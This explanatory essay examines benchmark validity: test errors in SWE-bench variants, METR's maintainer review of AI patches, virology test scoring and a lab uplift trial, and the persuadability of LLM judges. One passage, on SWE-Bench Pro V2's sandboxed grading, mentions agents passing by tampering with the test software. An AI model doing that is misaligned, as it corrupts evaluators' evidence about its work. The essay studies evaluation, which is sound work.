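Datacurve published its audit in May 2026. It took 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and ran ten model configurations on each task three times, for about 900 trials. An LLM judge decided whether each patch really solved the problem. Datacurve reports 8% false positives and 25% false negatives on its own page, while the news site VentureBeat reports 8.5% and 24%.

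These are probably both percentages of all trials, though neither page says so clearly. VentureBeat also reports that the tests gave the wrong verdict in 32% of trials, which is close to the sum of the two figures. If they were percentages of the wrong and the correct patches respectively, the overall share of wrong verdicts would have to be between 8.5% and 24%.

On that reading, the tests did worse than the figures suggest. If 500 of 1,000 trials passed, the 85 wrongly accepted patches would be 25% of the wrong patches, and the 240 wrongly rejected ones would be 37% of the correct patches.

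The audit has serious limitations. The judge was a language model and may have approved patches that the tests correctly rejected. All 900 trials came from 30 tasks, so a few badly faulty tasks could have raised the totals considerably. Datacurve was also launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, on which it reported error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1%. Still, OpenAI's engineers found a similar balance of faults. Low coverage was the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, while about 25% had other faults, most of which make correct patches fail.

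### How a score can be right when many verdicts are wrong

False acceptances raise a score and false rejections lower it, so they can cancel out. In the symbols used earlier, where *p* is the share of outputs that are correct, and *t* and *f* are the shares of correct and wrong ones that pass:

reported score = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose that a benchmark's tests pass 80% of correct patches and 20% of wrong ones, and that three agents each attempt 100 tasks.

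| Tasks really solved | Correct patches that pass | Wrong patches that pass | Reported score | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| 80 | 64 | 4 | 68 | 20 |

One verdict in five is wrong, but the middle agent's score is still correct. The weakest agent gains 12 points and the strongest loses 12, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 36. Faulty tests can therefore make agents look more alike than they are, even if the average score is accurate.

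The published results suggest that test errors partly cancel out in the average score on SWE-bench Verified. With 30 agents each attempting 500 tasks, there are 15,000 verdicts. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* would turn 2,184 passes into failures and lower the average score by about 15 points. The looser tests that Aggarwal and Hu used would turn 1,331 failures into passes and raise it by about 9 points. Both corrections together would change 23% of the verdicts but lower the average score by only about 6 points.

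This is a rough calculation. The top 30 agents may not have been the same in both studies, some patches that passed the looser tests might fail the stronger ones, and both corrections are probably too large. But the rankings are less stable than the average. Aggarwal and Hu's correction alone would change the rank of 28 of the 30 agents, some by up to ten places.

The cancelling is no help to a developer who uses the verdicts one at a time, as in training.

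### The benchmarks that have taken over

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI's repair of its own benchmark, dropped 89 of the 731 tasks and made specific repairs to another 391. These changes affected 66% of the benchmark, but that figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because 223 of the repairs changed only the files that control how the tests run.

When a test checked for something that the instructions left out, the engineers generally added it to the instructions instead of changing the test. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to solve the task from the revised instructions. If that solution failed the tests, the repair was not good enough. The new version of the benchmark also blocks agents' internet access and grades each patch in a fresh copy of the environment, so an agent can't pass by tampering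 with the software that runs the tests.

Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, so faulty tasks had evidently caused many of the strongest agents' remaining failures. In one task, which involved listing the applications installed on a computer, agents reported an application as "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample". No agent had passed before the repair. Once the instructions said to leave off ".app", all five systems described by Dan and colleagues passed.

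The high scores are weaker evidence that the patches are correct. Fuller instructions make the tasks easier, and models may have seen the public fixes in training. Dan and colleagues also did little to strengthen lenient tests. They dropped 33 tasks with insufficient tests and added a check to one other, but unlike *SWE-ABS*, they didn't systematically write new tests to catch wrong patches.

DeepSWE doesn't reuse old pull requests. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are original and the projects never merged the solutions, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Datacurve wrote the graders by hand to check what the program does, regardless of how its code is named or structured. This should prevent many false rejections, but a wrong patch can still pass if the grader's author didn't think of the case where it fails.

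Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists two coding benchmarks in the firm's current index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode 2.0. In Terminal-Bench, agents complete tasks by typing commands, and tests grade the results in an isolated environment, much as in the SWE-bench family. FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, holds code to the standards of software in actual use. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how many of the model's passing patches were poor. The research group METR has asked maintainers directly about the quality of passing patches.

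## What maintainers say about patches that pass

METR has compared test results with human review twice, first with its own staff as reviewers and then with maintainers. Both times, many patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Not all of them were wrong, though, because maintainers also send back code that works.

### What a maintainer checks beyond the tests

After merging a patch, maintainers have to keep it working alongside everyone else's later changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) breaks the decision to merge into six parts. The patch should solve the problem, break nothing else, pass the project's build and formatting checks, and change only what it needs to. Any tests that come with it should fail on the old code, because a test that passes with the bug present can't detect it. The code should also follow the project's conventions so that others can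 read it.

A patch is functionally correct if it solves the problem and breaks nothing. It is acceptable if a maintainer would merge it, which usually requires more than functional correctness. So a patch that "would not be merged" may fail to fix the bug, or may fix it in a way the project doesn't want.

One FrontierCode task is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it to print all the warnings in a C++ program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. Under the task's rubric, this is a blocker, a fault that rules out merging by itself.

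Reviewers also have to consider how a patch could affect other people's programs. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request for Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, that let users leave certain extra fields out of the output. The first version worked, but it changed a public format that other programs could depend on. A reviewer suggested adding an optional parameter instead, and the contributor did.

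He and his colleagues built 303 repair tasks around review comments like this one. Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the reviewer's requirement. Of 644 patches that fixed the bug, 221 (34%) broke the requirement, even though the task stated it. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary patches, because they kept only tasks where a natural fix could break the requirement.

### METR's first comparison

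In METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. METR scored the agent with the developers' tests, which the agent never saw. The agent passed in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the developer's solution online.

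METR's staff then reviewed one submission for each of 15 tasks, looking for five kinds of problem. None of the 15 was ready to merge, including the four that had passed all the tests.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Major parts lack adequate tests | 10 | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 |
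| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other faults in code quality | 7 | 2 |

Two of the tasks needed no documentation. Submissions that passed were much more likely to have working core functions, but they had the other problems about as often as those that failed. Only four submissions passed, so the exact proportions mean little.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Every passing submission needed at least 15 minutes. Work that received full credit from the tests therefore still needed about a third of the time a developer would have taken to do the whole task. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff made them by comparing each submission with the developer's version, without involving the developers. Both projects are large and strict about documentation and testing, and many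 others would require less.

One passing submission was a stdlib function that cuts a piece out of a text, counting characters as a reader sees them. (A family emoji looks like one character, but a computer stores it as several.) The two versions work like this:

| | Developer's version | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Counting characters | Calls the library's existing `numGraphemeClusters` | Adds a new function, `findAllBreaks`, and counts the breaks it finds |
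| Checking the input | No type checks | Raises an error if the text or a position has the wrong type |
| Producing the result | Steps through the text and copies the characters in range | Finds where the range starts and ends, and cuts there |

METR judged the two versions functionally identical, and the 26 tests were thorough enough to make that believable. But the agent's version was longer, its type checks were redundant, and it duplicated counting code already in the library, so maintainers would have to look after both. The submission also had shortcomings in its tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that repairs would take 15 minutes.

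Another task was harder to judge. The agent had to write a function that applies an operation to every element of an array. The agent's version returned the array afterwards, while the developer's returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify what the function should return, and the tests didn't check it.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR's first study had a single model and no maintainers among its reviewers. In March 2026 METR published a larger one, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* ("PR" is short for pull request). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, as follows:

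1. METR took patches by five models from Epoch AI's benchmark runs and removed leftover debugging files.
2. It uploaded them to private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of each task.
3. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, the site where they normally do this work. METR didn't tell them which patches came from people and which from models.
4. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.
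5. METR counted patches that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, without sending most of them for review.

The maintainers may have guessed whether an AI or a person wrote some of the patches, since AI code has recognisable patterns and the human patches were already in the projects. They also saw several attempts at the same task, in separate batches. METR checked whether this made them harsher or more lenient over time and found no sign of either.

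Counting every failed patch as rejected assumes that the tests never fail a good one. METR had maintainers look at 31 failed patches covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. But METR hadn't chosen those patches at random, and the audits of SWE-bench Verified found many more unfair tests than this check suggests. Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would have passed about another 9% of all patches from the leading agents. If maintainers had accepted those as often as they accepted other passing patches, METR's main result, a 24.2-point gap, would shrink by about five points.

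### Adjusting for reviewers who reject merged code

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their own project made years ago. To measure this, METR slipped 47 previously merged reference patches in among the AI patches. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches. Many of the rejected ones were close, since the maintainers rated about 85% of all the reference patches at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

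A model that wrote patches as good as the reference patches would therefore have only about 68% of them accepted. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. The test scores need no correction, because every reference patch passes the tests.

After the adjustment, test scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than maintainers' acceptance rates. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Those two gaps imply the following averages:

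| | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches | about 58% | about 23% | about 33% |
| Reference patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Maintainers thus accepted about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. In METR's summary, roughly half of passing patches would not be merged.

The adjustment has two weaknesses. First, dividing by 68% allows for maintainers who reject good patches, but not for those who accept bad ones. If maintainers also accepted one in ten of the patches that deserved rejection, the share of passing patches worth merging would be about 51% instead of 58%. Second, the 68% comes from only 47 patches, so it could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. METR's margins of error leave out this uncertainty, which puts the adjusted gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points.

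The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is impossible to tell whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's own.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. METR is confident that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot, but less sure of the exact figures, because the benchmark's tasks don't vary enough in length to estimate them precisely.

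### Why the maintainers rejected patches

A maintainer who rejected a patch could give one of three main reasons: the patch didn't solve the problem or had bugs of its own, it broke other code, or its code quality was too low. How often maintainers gave each reason differed between models.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | (Oldest model, the starting point) |
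| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more patches accepted than for 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without working properly |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Few more accepted than for 3.7 Sonnet, but many that would have failed the tests now fell short only on quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker on code quality than the Claude models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

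Test scores can mislead. Opus 4, for example, passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches than of its predecessor's.

METR shows the split between the three reasons in a chart but describes it only in general terms. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to basic functional errors. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* failed 19.8% of passing patches from the leading agents on the same benchmark. If the same share of METR's passing patches were faulty, functional faults would account for about 11 of the 34.9 points in the unadjusted gap, or roughly a third. This rough estimate could be too high, since some of the patches that *SWE-ABS* failed may have been correct, or too low, since maintainers can notice faults that no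 test covers.

Maintainers rated how close patches were to being mergeable. When METR counted patches rated more than 80% of the way there as successes, the unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about another 11 points came from patches that were nearly finished. Most of these probably had problems of style or convention, though some may have had small bugs. About a third of the gap remains unexplained, and there is no published figure for how much of it came from patches that broke other code.

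Experts have also found functional faults in security patches that pass tests. *SecProbe* (2026) reports that a security expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing vulnerability patches incomplete. The expert reviewed only patches on which two ratings differed widely, so the real number could be higher.

### Weak evidence that the gap is growing

METR fitted straight lines to the five models' results by release date. Adjusted acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. If real, it would mean that the tests were becoming more misleading. When METR left out GPT-5 to keep only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the trend was the opposite. METR calls this weak evidence,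 and five models are too few to settle whether the gap is growing.

### One attempt, missing checks and better prompts

METR doesn't claim that these agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise. An agent that could read the comments might have fixed many of the faults. This affects how to interpret the gap, but not its size. The benchmark score also comes from a single attempt, and people often read it as the share of real problems an agent can resolve alone.

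METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, but they had to work without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every pull request. This could have made them too cautious or let formatting errors through. They also reviewed the reference patches without these checks, so the adjustment should remove some of the effect. However, METR helped the agents by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests, a problem in all four of the passing submissions from 2025.

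METR thinks better prompts would probably fix many of the quality problems, but two benchmarks suggest they wouldn't fix everything. FrontierCode's prompts include each project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, but Claude Opus 4.8, the best model when the benchmark came out in June 2026, scored only 34.3% on the hardest 100 of the 150 tasks. In *SWE-Gate*, a third of the working patches broke a requirement that the agent had been given. Neither benchmark measures how much the instructions helped.

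### What newer models have changed

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, expects gaps like this to close quickly because AI capabilities double every three to six months. As of late November 2026, METR had listed no repeat of the study with newer models in *Notes*, its list of informal research updates.

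The closest substitute is Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects. It reports two success rates for each model. The "basic" rate counts patches that pass all the behavioural tests. The "tasteful" rate counts only those that also meet standards for code quality, such as avoiding bloat and following the project's conventions.

| Model | Basic rate | Tasteful rate | Share of passing patches that fail on quality |
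|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 36% |

Becker's prediction looks partly right. Opus 5.5 produced more than twice as many tasteful solutions as Opus 4.7, and a smaller share of its working patches failed on quality. But progress has been uneven, because Opus 5 passed the tests far more often than Opus 4.8 and most of the extra passing patches failed on quality, much as with Opus 4 in METR's study.

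Two language models, rather than maintainers, judged these patches, so this isn't a replication. The models compare each patch with an expert's solution, and Snorkel AI calibrated their pass marks against human reviewers. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that replacing a single judge with two lowered scores by about 4% on average. There is no equivalent of METR's 68%, so nobody knows how many good human-written patches the judges would reject.

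In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), maintainers write the grading criteria for tasks from their own projects. Some criteria test whether an agent looked beyond the literal request. For example, if a bug report describes a fault that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A patch scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, whether for function or quality, so these scores don't show how many rejected patches worked. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such tools.

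### Merged patches can be wrong too

A maintainer's approval is better evidence than a passed test, but maintainers miss things too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at 30 changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that maintainers merged. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower. Nearly half changed what the program did on inputs that their tests never reached. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown that the change worked.

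Human patches have similar problems. While preparing its new tasks, Cognition often found overlooked edge cases in solutions that projects had already merged, and in one case a security hole. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution now differs from the merged one. Some of the reference patches that METR's maintainers rejected may therefore have had real faults. If so, METR's adjusted figures compare AI patches with ordinary, sometimes faulty merged code, and a stricter standard would lower those figures.

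## The Virology Capabilities Test: examining practical knowledge

Advice about a failed laboratory experiment is much harder to check than a software patch, which anyone can run on another input, so graders usually compare the advice with what experts would say. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) works this way. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published it in April 2025. AI companies use it because a model that can help virologists develop vaccines might also help someone misuse a virus. Language models now score far above the virologists who took the test, but it is less clear how much practical help models with those scores can give.

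### Why troubleshooting is hard to grade

Suppose a loaf of bread fails to rise. Old yeast, a cold kitchen or too much salt could explain it, and a good cookbook would mention all three. An experienced baker might pick the right one after handling the dough, yet struggle to explain how. The baker is using tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people learn by doing or from colleagues and seldom write down. Virologists rely on it too, and SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* says much of it is found in "lab meetings and hallway conversations".

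All three explanations of the failed loaf would look right to a grader without that knowledge. The direct test is to follow the advice and repeat the experiment, which can take days or weeks. Even then, one attempt proves little, because good advice may fail when something else goes wrong, and bad advice may appear to work if the first failure was a fluke.

### How SecureBio built the test

SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at an academic conference. All had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. They wrote questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions, and neither writers nor reviewers knew who the others were. Finally, SecureBio removed the questions that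 people without the expertise could answer by searching the web.

More than 500 questions were narrowed to 322, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only. SecureBio left out general methods of molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

Published accounts give different numbers of contributors. SecureBio reports that 68 experts contributed the original 500 or so questions. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, reports that 57 virologists helped develop the finished test. The smaller number may include only people whose questions made it into the finished test, but neither account explains the difference.

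### Formats and scoring

The questions come in three formats. A respondent can choose the one correct answer, select every correct statement from a list, or write a free answer that someone grades with a rubric. The free answer is closest to a real request for help, but it needs a grader who can judge biology. RAND has also tried to automate this grading.

SecureBio recommends the select-all format and used it to test the human experts, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI. A response is right only if it includes all the correct statements and none of the incorrect ones. If the key lists statements A, C and D, a respondent who selects only A and C gets no credit. Ho and Berg note that models score lower in this format than in the other two.

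All-or-nothing scoring makes guessing nearly useless. Five statements allow 31 possible selections, so a random one would be right about 3% of the time. But this scoring also hides partial knowledge, so *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) adds a second measure, the number of statements a respondent would have to add or remove to match the key.

### The scores in 2025 and 2026

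To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas where they considered themselves most expert. They could use the internet, and they had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. They averaged 22.1%. On the full test, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%.

The averages for people and models come from different sets of questions. SecureBio made a fairer comparison by scoring o3 against each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. Hendrycks and Hiscott put it in the 95th percentile. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the comparison was published.

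Scores have since risen further:

| Model | When tested or reported | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | mid-2026 | about 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | September 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 58% |

SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. The next figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and the Claude scores come from the system card (a report on capabilities and risks) that Anthropic published with Mythos 5.1. Small differences between these scores mean little. When Anthropic used an older version of its testing software, Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%, which reverses their order.

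The highest published score may belong to xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking. *Virology Capabilities Test*, a page on the benchmark-results site LLM Stats, lists the model at 61%. But the page classes VCT as a text benchmark, so that score may cover only the questions without images.

An expert average of 22.1% sounds alarmingly low, but it doesn't mean that virologists give bad advice almost four times out of five. Suppose that every question had five statements, and that a respondent had the same chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right would be that chance multiplied by itself five times:

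| Statements judged correctly | Questions entirely right | Closest published score |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 22% | Virologists, 22.1% |
| 85% | 44% | o3, 43.8% |
| 90% | 59% | Claude Mythos 5, 59% |

The real questions won't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows how all-or-nothing scoring could turn an 11-point lead on single statements into a doubled score. It also shows that a respondent who is right about most statements can still get most questions wrong. Even o3, which beat nearly all the experts, got more than half the questions wrong.

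### Whose answer is the key?

SecureBio describes each scenario in the test as "a few virologists' consensus" on how to solve a problem. It takes the low human scores to mean that individual experts often miss this consensus. It suggests that models find it more often because their training data contains the knowledge of hundreds of specialists, scattered across papers, patents and online forums.

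A group of experts can be right more often than any of its members. If five experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But virologists learn from one another, so a mistaken habit can spread through the field and their errors may not be independent. A model trained on their writing would probably pick up the same habit. Its wrong answer would then match the answer key and be marked correct.

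Open Philanthropy's grant announcement, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025), says that SecureBio received $37,000 in March 2025 to test a group of experts working together. The results would help check SecureBio's interpretation. If groups score far above 22%, individual experts probably lack knowledge that their colleagues have. If groups do little better, the answer key may reflect the views of the particular people who wrote and reviewed each question.

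SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. The models may be wrong, the key may be wrong, or each answer may work under different laboratory conditions. The scoring rule counts all of these cases as model errors.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on five of 100 questions, and a model loses those five marks as well as the marks for its own mistakes. If it makes 50 mistakes of its own, the key accounts for five of the 55 lost marks. If it makes only five, the key accounts for half. Some of the questions that the best model is marked wrong on may then be the most useful to examine.

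The web-search screening may have made faulty answer keys more common. People searching the web are unlikely to match a key that is wrong in an unusual way, so a question with such a key would tend to survive. If 25 of 500 questions had faulty keys and all 25 survived the cut to 322, their share would rise from 5% to nearly 8%. The expert reviewers presumably caught some of these faults.

Nobody has published an error rate for the answer key, so it's hard to know how high a perfect respondent could score. In 2025 Anthropic described the test as saturated, meaning it could no longer measure improvement, because its model had passed the human average. Ho and Berg disagreed, because the best score was then 43.8% and they thought it implausible that half the questions were unanswerable. Later models have proved them right by scoring well over 50%.

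The real ceiling could still be well below 100%. In the five-statement example, a model that misjudges one statement in ten scores 59% against a perfect key, but so would a perfect virologist if the key were wrong about one statement in ten. To tell these cases apart, new experts would have to review the disputed questions or, where possible, researchers would have to test them in the laboratory.

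"Correct" therefore means something narrower on this test than in ordinary laboratory work, where a virologist with a failed experiment wants advice that makes the next attempt succeed. Some of the question writers may have seen their answers work, since they drew on their own experience. But the validation that SecureBio describes is review by other experts, so a high score shows agreement with them. Their agreement is good evidence about what works, and probably the best available for hundreds of questions at a reasonable cost.

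### Why low scores are easier to interpret than high ones

Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on biology tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is ambiguous. A model that can't recognise good advice in a list is unlikely to give it unprompted. But even a model that can may be of little use to someone who describes the problem badly, overlooks the detail that matters or can't carry out the advice.

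They also distinguish *somatic* tacit knowledge, the physical skill acquired through practice. A written question can test whether someone recognises a healthy sample in a photograph, but not whether they can handle one without spoiling it. Ho and Berg think that sceptics may overstate the importance of this skill, but expect that only physical trials could settle the matter.

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer the questions and the test format didn't understate its knowledge. A model may refuse to answer because of its safety training, and a refusal reveals little about what it knows. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than half the questions on one of its other biology tests and more than 90% on another, yet did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. The select-all format can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it would in conversation.

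Hendrycks and Hiscott draw a stronger conclusion from high scores. They consider the test "a reasonable proxy of genuinely useful virological ability" because its questions are specific and come from practical work. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, likewise concluded that the results suggest AI has surpassed human experts in practical virology knowledge. Ho and Berg partly agree, regarding VCT as much more informative than two other common biology tests, one built from published information and the other resembling a science quiz.

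SecureBio partly accepts the common objection that only an expert could ask such detailed questions, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point of needing expert help. VCT covers the problems on which virologists think people are most likely to fail without that help. SecureBio also asked some participants about their own work. Almost all expected a model with this level of skill to make them much more productive, but none was using language models at the time, so in 2025 there was little everyday experience to compare with the scores.

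In the same year, Anthropic tightened its safeguards because, after improved test results, it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. That decision fits Ho and Berg's argument, since the company did not need proof that the model would help. Anthropic still treats 22.1%, the human average, as the level at which a VCT score becomes notable. Its current models all score more than twice that, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

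Some newer tests try to reflect daily laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI argues that ordinary results are often ambiguous or conflicting, and that tests built from images selected for scientific papers may miss this. But these tasks still don't test work at the laboratory bench.

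### What happened in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models helped beginners with practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and they spent eight weeks on tasks that modelled parts of a virology workflow, using low-risk materials. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the usual safety filters. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

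The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An analysis of all five tasks combined, which they added afterwards, suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

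Novices appear to gain much more from AI on written tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered questions from several biology tests, including VCT. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a more than threefold increase that exceeds the top of the range in the laboratory trial. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different people and tasks. The exception among the written tests was a set of longer virology tasks, on which novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. The study treats these scores as similar.

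Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not make full use of the models. Experts wrote VCT's questions in technical language and chose what information to include, but a beginner has to work out what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Two-thirds of VCT's questions include an image, but 40% of the trial's AI group never gave a model an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a physical technique.

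Anthropic noticed a similar difference between users when it tested Mythos 5.1 in 2026. People who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. A model's advice may therefore be more useful to an expert than to a beginner, even if both get the same answer.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often incorrect, so the beginners' lack of tacit knowledge doesn't entirely explain the trial's result. The errors are less surprising given that o3 got more than half of VCT's questions wrong while beating 94% of the experts. A beginner following a model's advice needs to know how often it is right, which a percentile doesn't show.

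Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 gave this kind of advice more accurately than those from mid-2025. The trial is therefore a poor guide to what beginners could do with current models. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise calls the result a snapshot and recommends repeating the study regularly.

Trials can overstate or understate risk. This one gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which someone starting from nothing would not have, but they had only eight weeks to do the work and learn to use AI well. In reflections published by METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors still thinks the result suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from test scores. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating VCT, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The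 co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check how well the cheaper tests predict practical results.

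## Why a language model acting as grader can be persuaded

An LLM judge often has to go by how convincing an answer sounds, because it reads the answer without trying it out. A beginner who can't test a model's advice is in a similar position. A reference answer helps a great deal when a question has one right answer. Without a reference answer, a good explanation can be enough to get a wrong answer accepted.

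### What a judge receives and returns

An LLM judge may grade one output at a time or compare several, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). It may return a score or a ranking, often with an explanation.

A judge's instructions depend on whether it has a reference answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tells the judge to be "a strict grader" and decide whether the final answer matches the reference. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives the judge no reference and asks it which of two responses is better, considering qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail. It also tells the judge to ignore the responses' order and length.

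Without a reference answer, the judge in effect has to solve the task itself. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the response is 398. A judge given the reference answer, 408, only has to compare the two numbers. Without it, the judge has to do the multiplication, and will accept 398 if it makes the same mistake.

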